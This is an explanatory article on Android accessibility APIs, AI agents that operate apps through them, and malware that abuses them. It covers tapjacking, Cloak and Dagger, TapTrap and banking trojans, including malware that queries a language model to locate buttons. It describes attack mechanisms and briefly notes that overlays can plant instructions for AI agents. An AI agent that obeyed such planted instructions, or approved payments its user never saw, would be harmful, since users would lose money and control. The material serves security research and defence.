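# What happens to assistive technology interfaces when AI agents become their main users

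## What accessibility interfaces do and why AI agents use them

Assistive technology is software or hardware that lets a disabled person use a computer or phone. A screen reader speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. A switch control lets someone who cannot use a touchscreen operate a phone with one or two buttons. These tools need to read what other programs display and act on it, so operating systems and web browsers provide a programming interface for this, called an accessibility API. The API gives assistive technology an accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons, fields, text and states on the screen.

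Android has had an accessibility API since version 1.6. *Kindness is a Risky Business* (Diao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes its two functions as turning unusual input, such as speech, into commands that apps accept, and turning what the system displays into another form, such as sound. According to the paper, vendors build these features partly because US federal law requires them.

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to achieve a user's goal. To book a train or pay a bill in someone else's app, an agent has to find out what is on the screen and use the controls. *HIDAgent* (2026), which presents a toolkit for agents that operate a device from a second computer, says that screen readers and agents both need far-reaching permissions because they interpret running apps and send commands to them.

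### App isolation and its exception

An Android app cannot normally see into another app or operate it. Android gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. Google's *Application Sandbox* explains that if one app tries to read another's data, the attempt fails because the app lacks the necessary privileges.

Programs on desktop systems have traditionally run with the full authority of whoever is logged in, so ransomware can encrypt a person's files without breaking any security rule. Android's designers wanted to avoid this. According to *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Android does not treat an app as a fully authorised agent of its user. An action should go ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer of the app concerned all consent. This also protects the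 user, because a malicious app cannot trick them into handing over data that a different app controls.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also list the threats that the model has to address, including reading content from another app's interface and input injection, in which software produces taps, swipes or keystrokes that other apps receive as if a person had made them. But a screen reader has to read other apps' interfaces, and a switch control has to press their buttons. Assistive apps therefore have to be partly exempt from the isolation between apps, as Huang, Backes and Bugiel point out in *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive* ("a11y" is a common abbreviation of "accessibility"). This exemption can let an app get around other permissions. For example, an app without permission to read the user's contacts can still collect them from the screen through the accessibility API while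 the Contacts app is open.

### A blind user pays a bill

Suppose a blind user opens an electricity company's app to pay £84. The screen displays the supplier, the amount, the due date and a "Pay" button. In the accessibility tree the button is one entry, or node, and the node holds roughly this:

- **Role:** button
- **Name:** "Pay"
- **State:** enabled
- **Position:** the rectangle that the button occupies on the screen
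- **Available action:** click, to which the developer can attach a description such as "pay this bill"

When the user slides a finger onto the button, Android sends TalkBack, its screen reader, an event (a short message reporting that something has happened in the interface). TalkBack responds by placing accessibility focus on the button. Google's developer guide *Create your own accessibility service (Views)* distinguishes accessibility focus from input focus, which determines where typed characters go. Android added accessibility focus in 2012 so that assistive technology could select any visible element, including ones a keyboard cannot reach. TalkBack then reads the node and says something like "Pay, button, double-tap to pay this bill".

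If the screen lists several bills, the label "Pay" doesn't identify which bill the button is for. Google's guide gives the similar example of a calendar in which a screen reader announces "4 PM" without the day. Since 2011, Android has let assistive technology move from a node to the nodes around it. In the list of bills, the node above the button would provide "Electricity, £84, due Friday".

When the user double-taps, the screen reader sends Android a request to perform the click action on the focused node, and the electricity app runs the same code that an ordinary tap on the button would trigger. Further events indicate that the button was clicked and a confirmation window opened, and the screen reader reads out the new window.

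The assistive app and the app on screen never communicate directly. According to Diao and colleagues, when the app on screen produces an event, a central Android service makes a few basic checks and passes the event to every assistive app registered for that kind of event. To act, an assistive app traces the event to its node and sends an action back along the same path. The assistive app has only the information in the events and the tree, and that information can be wrong. Google's *AccessibilityService*, the reference page for the API, warns that a node may hold outdated information because a window can change at any time.

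Other systems use different names for much the same design.

| Interface | Where it runs | How the "Pay" button appears | A screen reader that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccessibilityService | Android | A node of class Button with a click action | TalkBack |
| Apple's accessibility API | macOS | An element with the role AXButton and the action AXPress | VoiceOver |
| Microsoft UI Automation | Windows | An element of type Button that supports the Invoke pattern | Narrator |
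| AT-SPI (Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface) | Linux | An object with a button role and a list of actions | Orca |
| The browser's accessibility tree | Web pages | A node with the role "button" | Any of these, through the operating system's own API |

A browser builds its accessibility tree from the page's HTML and from ARIA, the web standard for labelling page elements so that assistive technology can identify them. An ordinary HTML button gets the role "button" automatically. A developer who makes a button from a generic HTML element has to add that role with ARIA. If the developer forgets, the element appears in the tree only as text, even though sighted users see a button.

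### An AI agent pays the same bill

Now the user tells an agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent's software fetches the accessibility tree, converts its nodes to text and gives the language model that text and the user's request. The model selects the enabled button named "Pay" under "Electricity". The software performs the click action on that node, as the screen reader did, and fetches the tree again to check whether a confirmation window has opened. The software repeats these steps until the model's output indicates that the task is done.

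In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) examined two frameworks for Android agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and found that both rely on the accessibility tree first and on screenshots second. The tree takes less computation to process than a series of images and is more reliable than images alone.

Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *TACTILE* that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a button, whether the button is enabled, or what should change on the screen if pressing it works. The accessibility tree usually contains the first two facts, and reading it again after the action helps with the third. Tactile, their software layer for desktop agents, raised the share of tasks that agents completed. It also splits risky actions into locating, drafting, verifying and submitting, so a payment would include a check between entering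 the amount and pressing "Pay".

A blind user with a screen reader hears "£84" and chooses to double-tap. When an AI agent does the same task, the data and the click are the same, but the model makes that choice. Unless someone has built in a pause, the user may not learn the amount until afterwards.

### How a user grants access on Android

On Android, an accessibility service does this work. It is part of an app that the user has allowed to read other apps' screens and act in them. Any developer can write one. The developer declares the service and the capabilities it needs, and protects it with a permission that lets only the Android system connect to it.

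Only the user can start the service, by switching it on in the device's settings. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a similar rule for Android's most dangerous permissions, called "special access" permissions. An app cannot request these through the usual pop-up, so the user has to find the setting. Android also displays a warning before an accessibility service starts. In a copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops a variant of the system, the warning states that the service "is requesting full control of this device" and that such control "is not appropriate for most apps". The developer may add an explanation of what the service is for, but Esper, a device-management company, points out that nothing restricts the service to that purpose.

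"Full control" is close to literal. Google's *Allow restricted settings*, a help page for ordinary users, describes it as reading the content on the screen and interacting with apps on the user's behalf. The API reference has a longer list, in which a service can receive events from every app, retrieve the contents of windows, perform gestures, take screenshots, observe key presses before the rest of the system gets them, open the notifications and lock the screen. Diao and colleagues sort these powers into eight capabilities. The developer decides which to declare, and the user can only accept or refuse the service as a whole.

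Diao and colleagues collected 91,605 apps from Google Play in 2018 and found accessibility services in only 337 of them. Over half of those apps had more than a million installations. Of the services, 58.8% declared that they would retrieve the contents of windows.

A service listens to all apps unless its developer limits it to named ones. Huang and colleagues checked for this limit in 101 services, which they divided into malware, utilities such as password managers, and tools for disabled people. It was missing from 49 of the 57 malware services, 24 of the 36 utilities, and all eight tools for disabled people. Eight is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a blind person needs the screen reader to work in the banking app, the settings, and any app they install later. Broad access is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, and a rule that cut off the broadest services would affect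 disabled people first.

Huang and colleagues think the access granted to assistive apps could be narrower still. They built a modified version of Android in which an assistive app consists of small modules, each in its own sandbox, and the system controls what data passes between them. A screen reader could then send text only to the speech output. They moved two existing apps to this design with acceptable loss of speed. However, every developer of an assistive app would have to rewrite it, and Huang and colleagues think no single policy is likely to preserve everything legitimate apps do while preventing all misuse. AI agents would make this trade-off harder, because an agent that sends the text of the screen to a language model on a remote server depends on the kind of data flow such a policy is meant to stop.

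### Three routes into another app

The accessibility tree is one of three ways for an agent to operate an app, and it is only as good as the labels the app's developer supplies. Liu and colleagues note that real trees are often incomplete, noisy, stale or misleading, and that drawing canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls may expose very little. If the electricity company uses an unnamed picture for its "Pay" button, the blind user and the agent both find an element with no name.

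Combining screenshots with input injection avoids that dependence. The agent's model locates "Pay" in an image of the screen, and the software injects a tap at those coordinates. This works on almost anything with a display, including apps whose developers never considered accessibility. It is also more error-prone, because the layout may have shifted since the screenshot or the software may confuse the image's pixels with the screen's. On Android, an accessibility service can take the screenshots and perform the taps itself, so one grant from the user allows both methods, although Android refuses the screenshot if the window contains secure content.

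This second route can also serve disabled people. Screen Reader Anywhere, a prototype in *HIDAgent*, continually takes screenshots of a device, identifies the buttons and text in them, and rebuilds them as an accessible web page on another computer. A blind person can then use that computer's screen reader to operate a device that has no screen reader of its own. The web page sometimes lags behind the device's screen, a problem older screen readers also had.

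The remaining route bypasses the screen. An app's developer declares a function, such as "pay bill", with fields for the account and the amount, and the agent calls it directly. The agent can't misread a button this way, but it can do only what the developer offers. Android's system for this is AppFunctions. A separate framework, Computer Control, lets approved assistants operate apps in a virtual display.

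Declared functions are also the only method that starts with the app developer's consent, which Android's security model calls for. An agent that uses the accessibility tree or screenshots needs permission from the user and the platform, but the developer, such as an electricity company, may never know that an agent used its app. Declared functions are less helpful to disabled people, however. Declaring a function for agents doesn't label any buttons, whereas agents that depend on the accessibility tree give developers a new reason to label them properly.

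### Why the interface cannot tell who is asking

A request to click "Pay" identifies a node and an action, but not the reason for the click. TalkBack sends the request when a blind user double-taps, an agent sends it when a model chooses the button, and banking malware sends it to move money. Such misuse is common. A 2022 Google analysis quoted in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) ranked misuse of accessibility services second among malware's methods of abuse, and Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes the problem as years old.

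Diao and colleagues count this among the design's basic shortcomings, because Android's framework does not restrict what an app can use the API for. Huang and colleagues looked for a technical difference that could make up for this by comparing how malware, utilities and tools for disabled people use the accessibility API. They concluded that the data and functions an app requests are not enough to distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. The difference depends on what the app does with the data afterwards, which cannot be monitored through the API.

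Requiring a physical touch would not solve the problem, because many of the people the interface is meant for never touch the screen. They press an on-screen button by speaking, moving their head or clicking a switch, and software has to turn that into a request before any app receives it. Android can check that a person is present through Protected Confirmation, introduced in Android 9. It lets an app require the user to press a physical button, confirming a message displayed by a protected part of the hardware, before it can use a cryptographic key. Mayrhofer and colleagues list it as a partial defence against input injection. It would stop malware or an agent from approving the £84 payment alone, but someone who cannot press the button would need another way to pay.

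Google has mainly responded by judging apps by their declared purpose. Its Play store policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, lets developers call an app an accessibility tool only if its primary purpose is to support disabled people. A general voice assistant does not qualify, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. A blind user who pays a bill through such an assistant is using it as assistive technology, but the policy classifies the app by its developer's intended audience.

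## Tapjacking and the Cloak and Dagger attacks

To switch on an accessibility service, an Android user reads a warning and taps a button on the same screen. This step protects the user only if the warning is visible and the tap reaches the button they think they are pressing. Tapjacking is tricking a user into tapping something other than what they think they are tapping.

Google's security guide for app developers describes tapjacking as the Android equivalent of clickjacking, an older attack on websites. In clickjacking, a web page lays an invisible copy of another site over its own content, so a visitor who clicks a harmless-looking link presses a button on the hidden site. According to *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017), researchers demonstrated the technique in mobile browsers in 2010 and against Android apps in 2012, and by 2016 malware was using it to trick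 users into making a malicious app an administrator of their phone.

A tapjacking app on Android typically uses an overlay, a window that one app draws on top of another. Overlays also have ordinary uses, such as Facebook Messenger's floating chat button or a music player's controls. A malicious overlay might cover a system window with a page from a game and let the user's tap pass through to the "Allow" button underneath.

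### What the two permissions allow

Fratantonio and colleagues studied apps that can both draw overlays and run an accessibility service. The overlay permission, SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, lets an Android app draw windows of any shape and appearance anywhere on the screen at any time. However, Android let an overlay either catch a tap or pass it to the app below, but not both, and did not tell the overlay's app where a tap in another app had landed. Without these limits, an app could have covered the keyboard with invisible windows and recorded everything the user typed.

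An accessibility service already had broad powers over other apps, although Android withheld the contents of password fields from it.

An attacker with only one of these permissions has trouble staying hidden. An app that can only draw overlays can collect a password with a fake login form, but it can't log the user into the real app, so the user sees the login fail. An app with only an accessibility service can press any button, but the user sees the screen changing by itself. An app with both can use the accessibility service to find out which app is open and press that app's buttons, while an overlay hides what is happening.

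Fratantonio and colleagues demonstrated twelve attacks on a Nexus 5 phone running Android 6.0.1. Three needed only the overlay permission, five needed only an accessibility service, and four needed both. In one of the combined attacks, the user typed a password into a fake form drawn over the Facebook app. The malicious app copied the password into the real form and pressed the real login button, which logged the user in as expected. In another, a video filled the screen while the accessibility service installed a second app underneath and gave it every permission.

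The attacks that used only an accessibility service worked because Android was designed to treat everything on the screen alike unless a developer marked it as sensitive. The keys of Google's keyboard and the number pad on the lock screen were treated as ordinary buttons, so a service could learn a password or PIN from the buttons the user pressed. A service could also read the one-time codes that people use as a second login step, and enter a stolen PIN while the screen was off.

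Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that this default saves developers a lot of work in making their apps accessible. A blind person unlocking a phone needs the screen reader to speak the numbers on the pad, so hiding those buttons from every accessibility service would lock some people out of their phones.

### How an app could get both permissions

In their paper on the Cloak and Dagger attacks, Fratantonio and colleagues (2017) reported that among 4,455 of the most popular apps on Google Play, 454 (10.2%) asked for the overlay permission, 24 used an accessibility service, and 17 did both. None of the 24 was designed purely for disabled people, and most were security apps such as password managers and antivirus programs.

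From Android 6, users were supposed to switch on the overlay permission for each app in the settings, and Google's guide still dates the requirement for explicit consent to that version. But Fratantonio and colleagues found that apps from the Play Store received the permission automatically. Apps built for Android 6 or later also showed no list of permissions during installation, so users had no notice that the app had this one. The researchers understood that Google wanted to avoid extra prompts in apps such as Facebook and Uber, which had hundreds of millions of users. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later versions of Android do require the user to grant the permission in the settings.

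The Play Store did not grant accessibility services automatically, but an app with the overlay permission could trick the user into enabling one with three taps, on the service's name, its switch and "OK" in the warning. Google had tried to prevent this after another researcher demonstrated a similar attack in 2016. Android began to mark any tap that had passed through an overlay, and the "OK" button rejected marked taps.

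This defence checked only whether something covered the exact spot the user tapped. An overlay could leave that spot clear and hide the rest of the window, including the warning. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that the defence would have failed even if it had checked the whole button, because someone who can see only the word "OK" doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Android also withheld the location of taps, but this did not help much because the malicious app could arrange its overlays so that a missing location indicated that the user had tapped the intended spot.

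The store's checks were also weak. The researchers submitted an app that requested both permissions and made no attempt to disguise a function that downloaded and ran more code. Google approved it within a few hours.

### The user study

To find out whether people would notice the attack, Fratantonio and colleagues recruited 20 people at their research institution, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and administrative staff. They told participants they were testing whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant did two tasks twice on the researchers' phone, once with the attack and once without, in random order.

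In one task, participants pressed "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK" in a simple app and watched an animation of about 20 seconds. Those three taps enabled the app's accessibility service, which installed the second app while the animation played. In the other task, participants logged into Facebook with a test account while the malicious app stole the password.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. In the login task, 18 noticed no difference between the two runs, and the other two saw graphical glitches caused by bugs in the prototype. The researchers then told participants that the app was malicious and let them examine the phone, but nobody could work out what had happened. Only two knew what the overlay permission did, five could correctly describe an accessibility service, and nobody knew about both.

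The sample was small and came from one institution, and people may pay more attention to their own phone and bank account than to a borrowed phone and a test login. But the participants also had advantages over a real victim, because they knew that the researchers were looking for noticeable effects and they could compare the attack with a normal run.

### Google's response

Fratantonio and colleagues reported the flaws to Google in August 2016 and described its response in their slides. Google rated the keystroke-recording attack that needed only overlays as moderately severe. For the attacks that used only an accessibility service, it closed the report in September as working as intended, rated the problem as highly severe in October, and decided against a fix in November because "limiting those services would render the device unusable".

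In May 2017 Google promised to update the documentation instead. It then removed the statement that events from password fields never contain the password. Fratantonio and colleagues mocked this as patching the documentation rather than the code. Still, Google's reason for leaving the services alone has some merit, since the same access lets disabled people use the lock screen and the keyboard.

In July 2017, all the attacks still worked on Android 7.1.2 with that month's updates. After wide press coverage, Google said it had updated Play Protect, its malware scanner, to block apps that used the attacks, and that Android 8 would include further protections. Test versions of Android 8 stopped the overlay-only keystroke attack and appeared to stop attackers from using overlays to trick users into enabling an accessibility service.

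The accessibility attacks proved more persistent. In *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, Kalysch, Bove and Müller repeated several of the earlier attacks on Android 8 and 8.1 and added their own. An overlay and an accessibility service together could still steal passwords on both versions. They also examined the 1,100 most downloaded apps on Google Play and found 99.25% of them vulnerable to their attacks. They sent Google seven bug reports between December 2017 and March 2018. Google declined to fix three of the bugs and rated the other four either low severity or not serious enough for a security bulletin.

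Kalysch and colleagues think Google has to solve the problem, because almost no app developers had protected their apps. In the meantime, they suggest that developers remove sensitive information from the events their apps send to accessibility services, or suppress some events. But screen readers receive the same events, so a developer who does this carelessly could make a login screen silent for a blind user.

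### Later limits on overlays

Android's later defences mostly restrict overlays rather than accessibility services. The main changes are in the table below.

| Android version | Change | What the change does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | System windows can hide other apps' overlays | System windows for which Google or the phone maker has not switched this on |
| 12 | Any app can hide overlays above its own windows | Apps whose developers do not use the option |
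| 12 | Android blocks taps that pass through another app's overlay | Several exceptions, including sufficiently see-through overlays |
| 16 | Developers can close sensitive parts of an app to accessibility services that are not declared accessibility tools | Apps that do not mark anything as sensitive, and services that carry the label |

The most general of these is Android 12's rule on taps, because it works even if the developer of the app underneath does nothing. Google's *Behavior changes* says the rule still lets a tap through a completely transparent window, or through permitted overlays whose combined opacity is at most 80%. Google's developer documentation justifies the opacity limit by saying that users have already agreed to let the app draw overlays. This justification is weak if users did not understand what they agreed to, and only two of the 20 people in the 2017 study knew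 what the permission did.

The rule also exempts windows that Android trusts. Google's list of these windows, as copied on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, includes those that belong to accessibility services. Assistive technology has good reason to draw over other apps, for example to frame the item that a screen reader is reading. But malware that gets a user to enable its accessibility service is exempt too, and banking malware already tries to get that access for the other powers it gives.

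Android 16 lets developers mark a login form or payment confirmation as sensitive, so that only services that declare themselves accessibility tools, through the isAccessibilityTool label, can read or operate it. Unlike the earlier defences, this one limits what an accessibility service can do and exempts tools for disabled people. Its value depends on services using the label accurately, which Google's store rules govern.

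Even the protection for Android's own windows has been incomplete. Zhou and colleagues studied the system windows that Google protected and found that most shared three features: another app could open the window directly, the window did something sensitive, and the user needed only one tap to approve it. They then built a tool to find unprotected windows with the same features and ran it on eight versions of Android from Google, Samsung, Vivo, Xiaomi and Honor.

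The researchers found 49 unprotected windows. In Google's own versions, the number fell from 27 in Android 10 to 16 in Android 11, 10 in Android 12 and 7 in Android 13. Other phone makers' versions of Android 12 had more than Google's, with 26 in Samsung's, 22 each in Vivo's and Xiaomi's, and 14 in Honor's. All ten windows unprotected in Google's Android 12 were also unprotected in the other companies' versions. By the time of publication, the companies had confirmed 15 of the findings.

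One of the unprotected windows warned users that an app might be harmful. Zhou and colleagues showed on a Pixel 6 that an overlay could hide the warning and lead the user to tap "Open anyway".

Zhou and colleagues point out that overlays would be almost unusable if Google hid them above every system window, because people spend so much time in system apps such as the home screen and settings. Someone therefore has to decide which windows are sensitive, and each new version of Android can add windows that nobody has checked. Android 11 added two unprotected windows and Android 12 added one.

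### TapTrap

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of tapjacking that needs neither an overlay nor any permission. The attack uses the animations that Android plays when one screen replaces another. An app can open a screen from another app and choose the animation, such as a slow fade-in. A malicious app can choose one that leaves the new screen practically invisible, so the user still sees the old screen but their taps go to the new one.

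Android 12's rule did not prevent this because the tap never passes through an overlay. The invisible screen is in front and receives the tap normally. The attack still worked on Android 15.

TU Wien Informatics' *TapTrap!* (2025) describes a game the researchers built in which players tapped small bugs to collect points. The game opened another app, such as a browser, and placed the bugs where the attack required a tap. These taps could give the game permission to use the camera, for example, and the paper says that an attacker could also use the technique to wipe the phone. In a test with 20 people, every participant failed to notice at least one version of the attack. This is a weaker result than in the 2017 study, where nobody suspected anything, but this time the malicious app needed no permissions.

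Beer and colleagues also analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store. They found none that used TapTrap, but 76.3% were vulnerable to it.

Browser makers responded first. The code repository for *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina, Roth and Lindorfer, 2025) lists fixes in Chrome 135 and Firefox 136. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had also fixed the vulnerability by July 2025. Users of other versions could protect themselves by turning off animations in Android's accessibility settings.

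Google (2025) listed two high-severity flaws in its December security bulletin that appear to correspond to TapTrap, although the bulletin does not name the attack. Both have fixes for Android 13 to 16. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025) describes one flaw as tapjacking made possible by an insecure default in the screen transition code. The other flaw is in the same code and, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), could lead users to grant permissions unknowingly.

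### Consent on a screen that another program can change

In all these attacks, Android received a real tap, or a click from a service the user had apparently enabled, and treated it as the user's decision. Consent given on a screen is weak evidence of what someone wants if another program can change what the screen shows or press its buttons. Better wording in the warning would not have helped people who never saw it.

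Fratantonio and colleagues proposed that the operating system guarantee the conditions for consent. Developers would mark buttons and text as sensitive, and Android would hide all overlays while those items were on the screen. It would ignore taps on any marked item that had been covered within the previous few seconds, so that the user had time to read. Accessibility services could not press the marked buttons or read the marked text.

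The last of these restrictions would harm people who use assistive technology. To limit this, the researchers suggest giving full access only to apps signed by the system's maker. A built-in screen reader such as TalkBack could then still work, but an independent developer's switch control could not press the most important buttons on the phone.

Without such a restriction, an AI agent that works through an accessibility service can press the confirmation button meant for its user, so a confirmation window in the app cannot prove that the user approved a payment. Overlays can also mislead the agent itself. Deivasigamani and colleagues list them among the places where an attacker can plant instructions for it.

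## Banking malware that uses the accessibility service

Fratantonio and colleagues tried their attacks only on test phones, but criminals had already abused the accessibility service. In 2015, adware called Shedun persuaded users to enable its accessibility service, then used it to install other apps without asking. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has covered the practice since October 2017 in *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017).

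Much of the abuse since then has come from banking trojans, apps that pose as something harmless and steal money from bank accounts. At first they used the accessibility service mainly to collect passwords, by showing fake login forms or recording typed text. The criminals then logged in from their own devices.

An accessibility service that can press buttons can also approve permission requests by pressing "Allow". MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019) describes how Cerberus gave itself further permissions this way, and how TrickMo clicked through pop-ups before the user had time to react. After switching on the service, the user of an infected phone may never see the later prompts.

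Newer families move the money on the phone itself, either automatically or with a criminal operating it remotely. The table gives the year researchers first described each family in detail. Many families share the same abilities, so an entry is not always the first example of its kind.

| Year | Family | What it did with accessibility access |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DoubleLocker | Made itself a device administrator and the phone's home screen, then demanded a ransom |
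| 2018 | A trojan aimed at PayPal users | Pressed the buttons in the PayPal app to send money |
| 2019 | Gustuff | Filled in transfers in banking apps and closed antivirus apps |
| 2019 | Cerberus | Recorded typed text, granted itself permissions and blocked its own removal |
| 2021 | Anatsa, also called TeaBot | Showed criminals the screen live and let them operate the phone |
| 2021 | SharkBot | Made transfers automatically and got past extra login checks |
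| 2023 | Chameleon | Switched the phone from fingerprint or face recognition to a PIN |
| 2025 | Crocodilus | Copied the secret keys of cryptocurrency wallets from the screen |
| 2025 | Albiriox | Gave criminals a live view built from the accessibility tree |
| 2025 | DroidLock | Combined remote control with a ransom demand |
| 2026 | PromptSpy | Asked a language model where to tap in order to keep itself running |
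| 2026 | RatHat | Asked a language model to find buttons and text on the screen |

Faster payment systems have made automatic transfers more attractive to attackers, because a bank has little time to stop a payment that arrives within seconds. *PixStealer* (Wernik and Melnykov, 2021) describes trojans that abused accessibility services and targeted Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system. Pix was less than a year old at the time and already handled 40 million transactions a day.

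*DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this malware. The researchers collected 9,850 samples that had appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, between August and December 2022. Much of this malware downloads its attack code only after it finds a particular app on the phone, so they ran each sample on a real phone and simulated the presence of about 37,000 popular apps.

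The researchers could identify the targeted apps in 4,291 samples. Of the 215 apps targeted, 159 were banking apps. Only five were authenticator apps, which generate one-time login codes, but 70% of the samples targeted them. They also found that Cerberus, by then a well-studied malware family, could make automatic transfers in 12 apps that earlier reports had missed.

Once installed, the malware was hard to remove. Xu and colleagues found that 92% of all samples used the accessibility service to stop users from switching it off, usually by leaving the settings page as soon as it opened. A similar share blocked attempts to uninstall the malware, and 89% interfered with the phone's security settings. Only 19% stopped users from turning the phone off. The researchers attribute this low share to the developers not wanting to alarm users.

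### Albiriox and its victims in Austria

Cleafy, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, describes one recent malware family in *Albiriox Exposed* (2025). Cleafy first noticed Albiriox in September 2025, when its Russian-speaking developers were offering a trial version to established members of criminal forums. In October they began renting it to anyone for $650 a month, and later $720, so criminals could use it without knowing how to write malware.

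The first campaign Cleafy found targeted people in Austria. They received text messages with links to a German-language copy of the Google Play store, which offered a fake app for Penny, a discount supermarket. In a later version, visitors chose a petrol company, spun a wheel of fortune and entered a mobile number to get a download link by WhatsApp. The page accepted only Austrian numbers.

The fake Penny app then showed a false system update and asked for permission to install other apps. If the user agreed, it installed Albiriox. With accessibility access, the criminals could watch the screen, tap, swipe, type, open and remove apps, and get the phone's unlock code. They could also cover the screen with a black overlay, probably to hide a transfer while they made it.

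Albiriox offers two live views of the phone. One is ordinary video, which many banking apps block by disabling screenshots and recordings. The other is built from the accessibility tree, which Cleafy says is meant to get around that block. Android still supplies the tree because blind customers' screen readers need the same text.

Cleafy found more than 400 targeted apps listed in the code, including banks, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges. But the fake login forms were unfinished. Cleafy thinks one customer of the developers probably ran the Austrian campaign. Cleafy published no figures for infections or losses.

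A target list shows which apps the malware watches for, so its length is a poor guide to the number of victims. The reported length also varies by source. For the same new version of the ToxicPanda trojan, Muncaster (2026) reports more than 140 targeted apps in *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps*, while ThaiCERT (2026) reports 349 in *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play*.

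Police figures are more informative. In November 2026 Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau announced that it had found a trojan on the phones of some victims of online banking theft. According to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), the trojan came with a fake app for watching short dramas and repeatedly showed instructions for enabling its accessibility service. Between September and 21 November the bureau's hotline received more than 100 reports of unexplained transfers, with losses of over NT$17.42 million (about half a million US dollars). The police examined only some of the phones, so the trojan may account for only part of these losses.

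Some criminals use the same access for extortion. Zimperium, a mobile security company, found malware called DroidLock on websites aimed at Spanish users. After the victim enables its accessibility service, DroidLock grants itself access to text messages, contacts, call records and audio. It can then fill the screen with a threat to destroy the user's files within 24 hours. It can also change the PIN and erase the phone, though unlike most ransomware it does not encrypt files.

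### Why the bank sees a familiar device

When a customer first sets up a banking app, the bank typically registers the customer's phone. If a criminal later enters the stolen password on another phone, the bank can ask for further proof. This check works because a phone is harder to copy than a password.

A criminal who can control a customer's phone remotely doesn't need to copy it. Suppose a criminal abroad uses a trojan to open the customer's banking app at three in the morning and send £900 to a new account. The request comes from the registered phone, through the genuine app and over the customer's usual internet connection. Any secret key the bank stored on the phone still works. Security companies call this on-device fraud.

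A one-time code adds little protection if it arrives on the infected phone. The Taiwanese trojan could read text messages and delete them. Some victims said the transfers took place at night and that they had received no codes, although the police did not say whether the trojan had deleted them. Authenticator apps have the same weakness. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 471 of 545 samples of a family called Bianlian could read codes from Google Authenticator.

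Taiwan's police recommend fingerprint or face recognition where possible, because it gives a trojan fewer passwords to record. The advice is sensible but limited, because Chameleon can switch a phone from biometrics to a PIN. A code or confirmation on a second device would be harder for the criminal to reach, but less convenient for the user.

Checks for unfamiliar devices still stop other kinds of fraud, and some of the Taiwanese victims lost money through logins from unknown devices. For on-device fraud, the bank has to look at other evidence, such as a new recipient, an unusual amount or how someone moves through the app. Cleafy, which sells products that combine signals like these, recommends this approach.

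Banks can also search the phone for suspicious accessibility services, but criminals have responded. A trojan called FjordPhantom disables these checks, according to *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026). Arntz (2026) reports in *Android malware creates a hidden copy of your banking app* that another trojan, Gigabud, can copy the banking app into a separate work profile to help hide fraudulent payments.

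### Malware that asks a language model where to tap

In February 2026 ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered PromptSpy, the first known Android malware that uses generative AI to operate the screen. The malware collects a description of the screen through its accessibility service and sends it to Google's Gemini, which returns the position of the next tap. PromptSpy repeats this loop, much as an AI agent does when it pays a bill, until Gemini's answer indicates that the task is complete.

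PromptSpy uses Gemini only to lock itself in the list of recent apps, a feature on many phones that makes an app harder to close. The gesture for this differs between manufacturers, so a script written for one phone may fail on another, but a language model can look for the right control on each. To steal money, PromptSpy gives a human operator remote control of the phone.

ESET had not detected PromptSpy on any of its customers' devices and thought it might be only a proof of concept. The company worked from samples that someone in Argentina had uploaded to VirusTotal. But it also traced a website that had distributed the malware and another that appeared to imitate Chase Bank, so somebody may have intended to use it against people in Argentina.

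RatHat, which Zimperium described in September 2026, relies more heavily on a language model. Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, says that the model, rather than a fixed script, determines where to tap or scroll. Victims download RatHat through text messages and advertisements for fake versions of apps such as Chrome. The malware then presses them to enable its accessibility service by falsely warning of a network restriction or promising money. It uses that service to switch on a developer tool that gives it powers outside Android's normal isolation between apps. Removing the app may not end the infection, because a hidden program can restore it.

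Xu and colleagues found that, for each technique they identified, the malware made an average of 19 calls to examine the screen and only about two to act on it. In attacks on banking apps, it made 29 calls to examine the screen. Most of the malware's calls therefore go towards recognising the right page and button, and a criminal has to revise the code that does this when a bank redesigns its app. This helps explain why criminals would want a language model, which can recognise a button labelled "Transfer" without instructions written for that app.

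The company that runs the model would find this misuse hard to spot. *New 'RatHat' Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) reports that RatHat sends the model harmless requests, such as finding the centre of a button or reading its text. An ordinary AI agent sends similar requests thousands of times a day. Zimperium did not name the model, but Poireault notes that a diagram in its report suggests Gemini.

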